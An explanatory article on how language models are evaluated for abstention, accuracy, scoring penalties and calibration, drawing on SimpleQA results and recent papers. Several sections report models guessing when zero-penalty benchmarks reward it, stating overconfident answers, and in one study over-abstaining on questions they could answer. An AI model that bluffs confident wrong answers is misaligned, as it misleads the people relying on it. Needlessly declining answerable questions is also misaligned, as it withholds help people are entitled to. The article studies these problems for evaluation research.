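# Trade-offs among abstention, response length, user satisfaction and accuracy in measuring language models

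## What do these metrics measure, and how can they move in opposite directions?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use one through conversation. People evaluate a model by asking it many questions and scoring the replies, mostly with four kinds of measures. Abstention measures record how often the model gives no answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Length measures count the words in a reply, or the tokens (the word fragments that models process). User satisfaction measures use ratings, votes between two answers, or continued usage to estimate how much people liked the replies. Accuracy measures compare the reply with an answer already established as correct.

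Accuracy and abstention figures mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a grader. The grader is now usually a second language model that reads the question, the key and the reply. Length needs no grader because code can count it. Product teams hold most of the satisfaction data because they can observe real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document, describes a router that picks a model for each ChatGPT query. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. Outside auditors lack this access, so they put their own questions to the public chatbots and sort the replies into their own categories, which may not match a benchmark's.

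The four metrics for one model may therefore come from four different sets of questions, which makes them hard to compare. But they can also conflict on the same questions in a single test, purely because of how they are calculated.

### Correct, wrong and declined

Take a test of N questions, each with exactly one right answer. Let C be the number of correct replies, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of questions the model declined. Every reply lands in one of these bins, so

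$$C + W + D = N.$$

The basic metrics all come from this identity:

- Accuracy is C/N, correct answers as a share of all questions, including the declined ones.
- The error rate is W/N, and the abstention rate is D/N.
- Coverage is (C + W)/N, the share of questions the model attempts, or one minus the abstention rate.
- Selective accuracy is C/(C + W), correct answers as a share of attempted questions only.

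Accuracy therefore equals coverage times selective accuracy. Accuracy alone does not determine the error rate, so a model with 22% accuracy may have an error rate anywhere from zero to 78%.

If a model attempts a question it would otherwise have declined, its accuracy and error rate can each rise or stay the same, but neither can fall. Its selective accuracy rises, on average, only if its chance of answering the new question correctly is higher than its selective accuracy so far. A model that starts guessing on questions it is unlikely to get right will therefore have higher accuracy, more errors and lower selective accuracy, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

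### A worked example

Results on SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in late 2024, show this in real models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote the questions, each of which needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which the two agreed. The annotators also had to drop any question that four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, all got right. Scores are therefore low by design and don't measure how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, after a third annotator answered a sample of 1,000.

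OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) compared two of the company's smaller models on this test. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are derived from them.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% | depends on the use |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
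| Coverage | 48% | 99% | depends on the use |
| Selective accuracy | 22/48 = 46% | 24/99 = 24% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its successor, but the successor has almost twice the selective accuracy. o4-mini got about 90 more questions right and about 2,100 more wrong.

Gpt-5-thinking-mini would have matched o4-mini's accuracy if it had guessed on the roughly 2,250 questions it declined and got about 4% of them right. If it had got 10% right, its accuracy would have risen to 27%, above o4-mini's, but its error rate would have climbed to 73% and its selective accuracy would have dropped from 46% to 27%. Whether those guesses would be an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it, and some scoring rules quantify that harm by deducting points for errors.

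OpenAI chose this pair to argue for different scoring rules, which favor its newer model, so an outside measurement is useful. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, provides one. It cuts the benchmark to 1,000 questions because the original had wrong labels and a lot of repetition (119 questions concern the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). On the cleaned set, GPT-5 Mini attempted 40.4% of questions, with an accuracy of 17.3% and a selective accuracy of 42.8%. o4-mini attempted 96.5%, with an accuracy of 23.0% and a selective accuracy of 23.8%. So o4-mini again has the higher accuracy and GPT-5 Mini the higher selective accuracy. The accuracy gap is also wider than the two points on OpenAI's version, which is not far above sampling noise. In the same comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranked ninth of thirteen models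 by accuracy and second by selective accuracy.

Selective accuracy can also mislead, because it ignores how many questions a model declines. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 4,325 has a selective accuracy of 100%. In a less extreme case, the system card reports an accuracy of 11% and an error rate of 31% for gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 reasoning models. Its selective accuracy is therefore 26%, higher than o4-mini's 24%, even though it gave fewer than half as many correct answers.

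Not every change involves a trade-off. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the error rate rose from 49% to 52%. The earlier version declined to answer 5% of questions and the later one 4%. Selective accuracy also fell, from 48% to 46%. The later version was therefore slightly worse on all three measures of correctness, whichever one is used to compare them.

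### Names and bins

The term "hallucination rate" has different meanings in different documents. For SimpleQA, the GPT-5 system card lists only accuracy and hallucination rate, so the abstention rate is the remainder. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the hallucination rate measures whether the model answered incorrectly, so it is the same as the error rate. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the GPT-5 card uses the term for the share of individual factual claims that contain an error. The benchmark AA-Omniscience uses it for wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not correct. By that last definition, the two models in the table would score 33% and 99% instead of 26% and 75%.

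A grader can also put the same reply in different categories. In an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. To find replies that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the replies whose marks varied most. Soft refusals and correct answers with extra information caused difficulty, so length can interfere with the measurement of accuracy even on one-line questions.

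The revised grading instructions changed some grades. For example, a model asked to name Barack Obama's children might reply that they are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The 2024 instructions class this as incorrect, while the 2025 instructions class much the same reply as not attempted, because it doesn't commit to any one answer. If a model often hedges this way, its error rate would fall and its abstention rate would rise, even though only the grading had changed.

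### Not knowing, refusing and asking back

Replies counted as declined have different causes. The model may not know the answer, such as an obscure person's birthday. It may know the answer but refuse under its maker's policy, as with instructions for making a weapon. Or the question may lack information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, so the right reply is to ask for it.

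Researchers classify refusals and abstentions in several ways. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) mainly separates cases where a model is unable to answer from cases where it is not allowed to. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a literature survey, traces the decision to abstain to the query, the model's knowledge or human values. It also includes partial abstention, where a model disclaims an answer and then gives one anyway. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) further separates refusals that cite a provider's rules from those that cite ethics.

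Graders tend to ignore most of these distinctions. SimpleQA's examples of "not attempted" include a plain "I don't know", a request for context about which Obama the user means, and a notice that the model cannot answer without searching the web. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses a similar grader that gives ignorance, refusal and vagueness the same letter. The judge in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts clarifying questions, statements of several perspectives, and notices that the system cannot handle images as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers, but they exclude policy refusals as a separate subject. Their judge, a small language model, matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models on this measure are somewhat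 suspect.

Suppose a model's abstention rate doubles from 10% to 20% between two versions. The new version may be better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. The developer may have tightened a policy, in which case some of the answers now withheld would have been correct. Or the model may ask for details more often, which helps users like the dog owner but irritates those whose questions were already clear. Each explanation calls for a different response from the developer, but the rate alone doesn't show which one applies. This ambiguity is probably small for SimpleQA, because its questions are mostly harmless and specify their own scope. Most of gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate presumably reflects missing knowledge, though this is an inference from the questions, since the grades don't record why a model abstained.

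*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports three separate rates: how often a model wrongly replies "I don't know" to an answerable question, how often it declines an unanswerable one, and how often it also correctly explains why the question is unanswerable. Behaviours that are measured separately may still be linked inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of these two kinds of refusal and finds a shared commitment to decline, which then takes a form specific to each kind. If this holds beyond the paper's controlled test set, training that changes one kind of refusal could well change the other.

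### Questions without an agreed answer

The discussion so far has assumed an answer key. Contested queries, meaning questions on which the public disagrees, complicate that assumption in one of three ways. Some concern disputed facts. Many people believe that vaccines cause autism, for example, but the evidence supports those who reject the claim. Some concern disputed values, such as whether the law should permit assisted dying, and people can disagree about these even when they accept all the same facts. Others have a true answer that the available evidence has not settled, such as whether the virus behind COVID-19 first reached people through a laboratory accident.

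Only the vaccine question fits the identity. No reply to the assisted dying question can be graded correct. The most accurate reply about the origin of the virus is that nobody knows yet, which a SimpleQA-style grader would count as declined. AbstentionBench labels such cases in advance, with one group for questions that have no commonly agreed answer and another for subjective questions. A model succeeds on both by not answering definitively. A high abstention rate is therefore a good result on those questions but may be a poor one on SimpleQA, which was designed to exclude disputed questions. That exclusion was incomplete, since Wei and colleagues found reputable sources that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

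Length and satisfaction can't be scored against an answer key. Accuracy is best at 100% and the error rate at zero. The best abstention rate depends on what the model knows. A model that can answer 22% of the questions should ideally decline the other 78%, which requires its confidence to track its chance of being right, a property called calibration. The length a response needs depends on the question. A date of birth takes a few words and an explanation of compound interest takes a few paragraphs, and either can be right or wrong at any length. Higher satisfaction seems better, since a company would rather please its users than annoy them, but according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Ratings can therefore rise because a model has found more right answers or because it has stopped admitting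 doubt about the wrong ones.

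## When does it pay a model to say it does not know?

The simplest scoring rule that deducts points for errors gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. L is then the number of correct answers it takes to make up for one error. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p(1+L) - L.$$

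Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which means

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The confidence threshold t is 50% when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (L = 1), 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. The penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). C. K. Chow published the threshold rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

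Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0. The threshold is then zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and it loses nothing on the other 364. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove more generally that if a grader awards only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention, then abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer. Better models won't remove the problem. OpenAI argued in 2025 that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or search tools, because some real questions are unanswerable.

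### The penalty that reverses a ranking

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero, a model's average score on N questions is (C − LW)/N, where C is the number of correct answers and W the number of wrong ones. On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% correct, 26% wrong) scores 0.22 − 0.26L and o4-mini (24% correct, 75% wrong) scores 0.24 − 0.75L. The two scores are equal when L = 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would accept more than 24 wrong answers for each additional correct one.

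The penalty per wrong answer at which the two models tie varies a little from run to run. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, so the models tie at a penalty of about 0.08. On the SimpleQA Verified figures, they tie at about 0.11. All of these penalties are so small that almost anyone who minds errors at all would rank the newer model, GPT-5-mini, first.

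Neither model does well once the penalty reaches 1, though. The score is then the net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, and OpenAI's figures give −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −0.51 for o4-mini. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\frac{C - LW}{N} = \text{coverage} \times (1+L) \times (\text{selective accuracy} - t).$$

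A model outscores one that always abstains only if its selective accuracy is above the threshold t. At L = 1, t is 50%. The two models have selective accuracies of 46% and 24%, so neither does better than always abstaining.

Either model might still do better by answering some questions than by declining them all, because selective accuracy is an average and some answers are much more likely to be correct than others. Gpt-5-thinking-mini could score above zero by withholding its least certain answers, provided those are the ones most likely to be wrong. A negative score can therefore result from knowing very little or from answering too readily, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

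### How popular benchmarks grade abstention

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, think zero-penalty scoring is a large part of why models still make things up. They first argued this in a September 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between datasets, training methods and finished models. If those benchmarks all set L = 0, a change that makes a model more honest about what it doesn't know looks like a step backwards.

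In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that feature on four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software bugs and counts an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken fix. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

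The survey's sample of ten evaluations is small and was chosen for prominence. Some less prominent tests do credit abstention, including one on social bias where the correct answer is often that nobody can tell. The larger gap in the argument is that the survey doesn't cover how developers respond to what benchmarks reward. Developers have plausibly trained models to guess because of these scores, but the paper doesn't test this experimentally. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than its predecessor's.

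Scoring may explain why false answers persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only if it appears in the text. In a simplified setting where every question has one arbitrary answer, they prove that the rate of false answers after this stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

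The proof relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a procedure that comes close to this lower bound. It memorises every fact in the training text. On any other question, it abstains as often as abstentions occur in the text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. The bound only covers models whose probabilities still match their training text in this way. Later training can break that match by making the model abstain more, so the theorem doesn't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished chatbot.

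### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the prompt. If benchmark makers deducted points for errors only when grading, the model would have to answer without knowing the penalty. An open rubric might offer full credit for a correct answer, 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error. This is the same rule as before on a different scale, since subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L again. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the version that rewards abstention because the threshold is easier to see in it. When L = 0, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

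Open rubrics reversed the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, even on plain accuracy. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. About 9% of the extra guesses were right. The older o4-mini had led on the standard test because it guessed more often.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a fix for hallucination. They used all the SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The fix was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the model abstains. The rationale is that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned and to vary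 its answer when it is guessing.

The table shows each model's average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no stated rule | Net score, no stated rule | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
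| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The error rate is the accuracy minus the net score. Without a stated rule, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, because some of the answers it withheld were correct, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy by 10 points and the error rate by 19, which makes it worthwhile once L is above about 0.5.

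The check improved every score in the table when the prompt stated the rule, but two details make this less impressive. First, the check was different in the accuracy column for open rubrics, where a judging step picked the better of the two answers because the prompt had told the model never to abstain. Second, the check also improved net scores when the prompt stated no rule, so a penalty in grading would have been enough to favour it. Stating the scoring rule, which took one sentence, mainly helped the models without the check. It raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

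Under the stricter rubrics, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The prompt had told them to abstain when they were less than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively, but the answers they still gave were correct less often than that. They abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

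### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Even a rise in abstention may have little to do with the threshold, because any mention of abstaining in the prompt could produce it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tries to separate the two effects. A compliant model answers exactly when its own probability of being correct is above the threshold t. We can't observe that probability directly, but we can easily check what compliance implies. If the model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, raising t should never make it answer more questions, and it should still decline at 90% any question it declined at 50%.

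Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four open model families. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those in the *Nature* experiment. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording for the rule, and some also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At t = 0.75, on 500 short factual questions, adding that instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the instruction included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

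With the line, the model already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so it had little room to go higher. But abstention did not rise without the line either, and fell by 5.5 points as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon also tried four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a checkpoint made decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. A sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced more abstention (55%) than the full scoring rule did.

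High abstention also meant frequent over-abstention. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5 with the line present. When Moon's prompts made it answer those questions, it got 32% of them right, so the line had prevented about 150 correct answers.

These failures could occur because the models can't estimate how likely their answers are to be correct, which they must do to apply a threshold. Moon ran a second test that supplied the probability. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, gave the chance that it was correct (70%, for example), stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a compliant model should give the answer when t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some of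 them gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied figure, so the test doesn't completely isolate the failure to apply the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in a smaller version of the test, yet the threshold still barely affected their abstention on ordinary questions.

Larger models respond more, according to Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, abstained more as the percentage rose and on questions where its measured confidence was low. But it did not follow the rule exactly. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%,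 but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a 10% threshold, even though a random pick from four options is right 25% of the time. This may be partly because the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds better than getting nothing.

The prompt's wording mattered here too. Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a 100% threshold. A separate experiment without stated thresholds gave better evidence that confidence itself affects the decision. When they altered Gemma's internal activations along a direction associated with high or low confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. So at least this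 model has a usable confidence signal that influences whether it answers. The harder part seems to be comparing that signal accurately with a number in the prompt.

A prompt can also state the penalty and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, penalties of up to 100 points per error. At L = 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, so it should decline almost all hard questions. The models still answered nearly all of them, and adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding changed very little. The models may have had trouble converting the penalty into a threshold, which could explain some of this, but not Moon's results, because Moon's prompt stated the threshold.

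Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold themselves afterwards, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. They take this as evidence that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. That may be true, but all ten models still averaged below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Stated confidence was much too high on this exam. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 points.

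The third approach is to reward abstention. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 70%. Their prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's coverage dropped from 97% to 56% and its selective accuracy rose from 47% to 65%, a clear improvement but still below the 70% threshold. Under the announced payoffs, the questions it attempted earned about 0.29 points each on average, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by declining them.

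When Zong and colleagues raised the error penalty from 1 to 100, the share of GPT-5 mini's attempted answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, that share fell to 28.5%. Abstaining then earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, so the model had no reason to answer anything, yet it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right. Moon's interpretation, which fits both sets of results, is that models respond much more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward.

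Simply permitting models to abstain has even less predictable effects. Zong and colleagues told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model from Meta, answered 0.2%. An evaluator who tried one phrasing on one model could therefore be misled about how willing models in general are to admit ignorance.

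If models don't apply the threshold reliably, outside software can do it by getting a confidence estimate for each answer and passing on only those above t. Moon tried this by asking each checkpoint, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and adjusting the probabilities using graded answers. At t = 0.5, the checkpoints answered 46% of questions with 71% selective accuracy, compared with 7% and 82% under the "I abstain" line. The external threshold scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. But the adjustment had used graded answers to the test questions themselves. When Moon instead tuned it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA's more obscure facts, the result at t = 0.75 was worse than declining every question.

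### Objections to scoring with penalties

People who use chatbots almost never state how confident the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and they accept that a test with no stated scoring rule is closer to real use. They argue that open rubrics, which do state the rule, measure whether a model can adjust to it, as students do when they guess in an exam but not in conversation. That ability is useful because a company deploying a model for medical questions could in principle write a strict confidence threshold into its instructions. But a good open-rubric score is weak evidence of what the model does when nobody mentions scoring. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when no rule was stated and 1.5% when one was. It makes sense to report both figures, since the open-rubric figure alone would hide the behaviour most users see.

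L is also hard to set, because the harm an error does depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. Abstaining can do harm too, but the scoring rule gives every abstention the same score. Zong and colleagues imagine an injured person who needs to know the deadline for filing a legal complaint. A friend who recently filed in the same court might reasonably answer despite some doubt, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer.

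Testing at several values of L deals with part of this objection, because some rankings hold across nearly the whole range and don't require agreement on a value. GPT-5-mini beats o4-mini at any penalty above roughly 0.1 in all three sets of results. Other rankings depend on the penalty. In the *Nature* experiment without a stated rule, GPT-5 had higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 against 0.37), but Claude had a slightly higher net score (0.07 against 0.05). Claude overtakes GPT-5 a little below L = 1. This is only an illustration, since Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn against treating the experiment as a controlled comparison of models. Still, a leaderboard with a single fixed penalty would make a ranking that depends on a judgement about harm look like a fact about quality.

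The remaining objection is that not all real replies are simply correct, wrong or declined. "I would guess 1912, but I'm not sure" gives the reader more information than a refusal and misleads them less than a flat "1912". Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and say that benchmarks should be able to handle such hedges. Hedging already interferes with measuring abstention. Under the plain scoring rule, Moon's grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no declared abstention in the first sentence. For one exploratory model, two ways of counting gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%.

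Asking a model to state its confidence with every answer would preserve the information in a hedge. Humanity's Last Exam already does this, and reports both accuracy and how far stated confidence departs from it. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this calibration measure as a substitute for penalising errors. A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving the user only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence.

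## Why is calibration hard to measure?

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, 40 of them should be correct. A single answer can't show whether 80% was the right figure, so evaluators have to group answers and compare their average confidence with the share that are correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts N answers into B bins by confidence, for instance ten bins that each span ten percentage points. In each bin, the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n in each bin:

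$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence c and its outcome z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better on both measures.

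### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group (75%) and 24 of the second (60%) correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in the first group and matches it in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. For the Brier score, a correct answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 22.2, so the Brier score, which is the average per answer, is 0.222.

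A model with the same 69 correct answers that states 69% confidence every time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.214. It beats the original model on both measures, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Relabeling the original model's 90% answers as 75% also brings ECE to 0 and lowers the Brier score to about 0.209.

The last column of the table, AUROC, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

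| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90% and 60%) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| Constant (69% every time) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| Relabelled (75% and 60%) | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

Relabelling fixed the calibration without changing the ranking, so the two are separate properties, but the Brier score combines them. An accuracy of 69% contributes 0.214 whatever the confidence, the original model's miscalibration adds 0.0135, and its modest ability to separate better answers from worse ones subtracts 0.0054. The constant model scores better because the miscalibration penalty it avoids is larger than the reduction it gives up.

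The difference matters when someone uses confidence to decide which answers to withhold. At a confidence threshold of 70%, the constant model withholds everything and scores zero. The relabelled model gives 60 answers, of which 75% are right, and earns 10 points over the 100 questions at the matching penalty for wrong answers. At a threshold of 80%, the relabelled model withholds all its answers, but the original model still gives the 60 it labelled 90% and loses 15 points. Confidence must rank answers well to be useful for choosing which ones to withhold, and it must also be calibrated for a threshold to have a fixed meaning.

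### Bins, samples and graders

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose the bin from 90% to 100% contains 50 answers at 91% confidence, all correct, and 50 answers at 99% confidence, of which 45 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the calibration error is zero. Bins half as wide would separate the two groups, giving an error of 0.09 and showing that the model was less accurate on the answers with higher confidence.

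Narrower bins contain fewer answers, though, so chance affects them more. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 20 answers at 75% confidence should get 15 right, but chance typically moves the count by one or two, which creates a gap of about 8 points between confidence and accuracy. With 2,000 answers, the typical gap is below one point. ECE uses absolute gaps, so these chance deviations add up across bins instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore almost always have a positive measured error, and splitting the same answers into more bins tends to raise it. In the worked example, 60 answers are enough to show that the model is overconfident at 90%, but its true overconfidence could plausibly be from 4 to 26 points.

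With several hundred questions, the choice of formula may matter less than these examples suggest. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared two ways of reading confidence from five open models on four question sets, using 734 to 1,155 questions for each pairing of model and question set. Replacing ten-bin ECE with any of three alternatives changed the difference between the two methods by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the prompt changed it by 0.287.

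Grading had a larger effect than binning. Kim and Kang's default rule accepted an answer if it matched the reference answer or either contained the other. Requiring an exact match cut accuracy by 10.6 points on average, with the answers and confidence figures unchanged. The models' stated percentages were already higher than their accuracy, so the stricter rule made them look more overconfident. One measure based on token probabilities was mostly lower than accuracy, so the same change made it look better calibrated.

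Faulty answer keys distort measured calibration most for strong models. On a test where 3% of the questions are faulty, roughly Wei and colleagues' estimate for SimpleQA, a model that gives the true answer to every question with 100% confidence would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03. It could lower that error by reporting lower confidence than its true accuracy warrants.

### Harder questions look like overconfidence

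Calibration error also depends on the difficulty of the test. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a, then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

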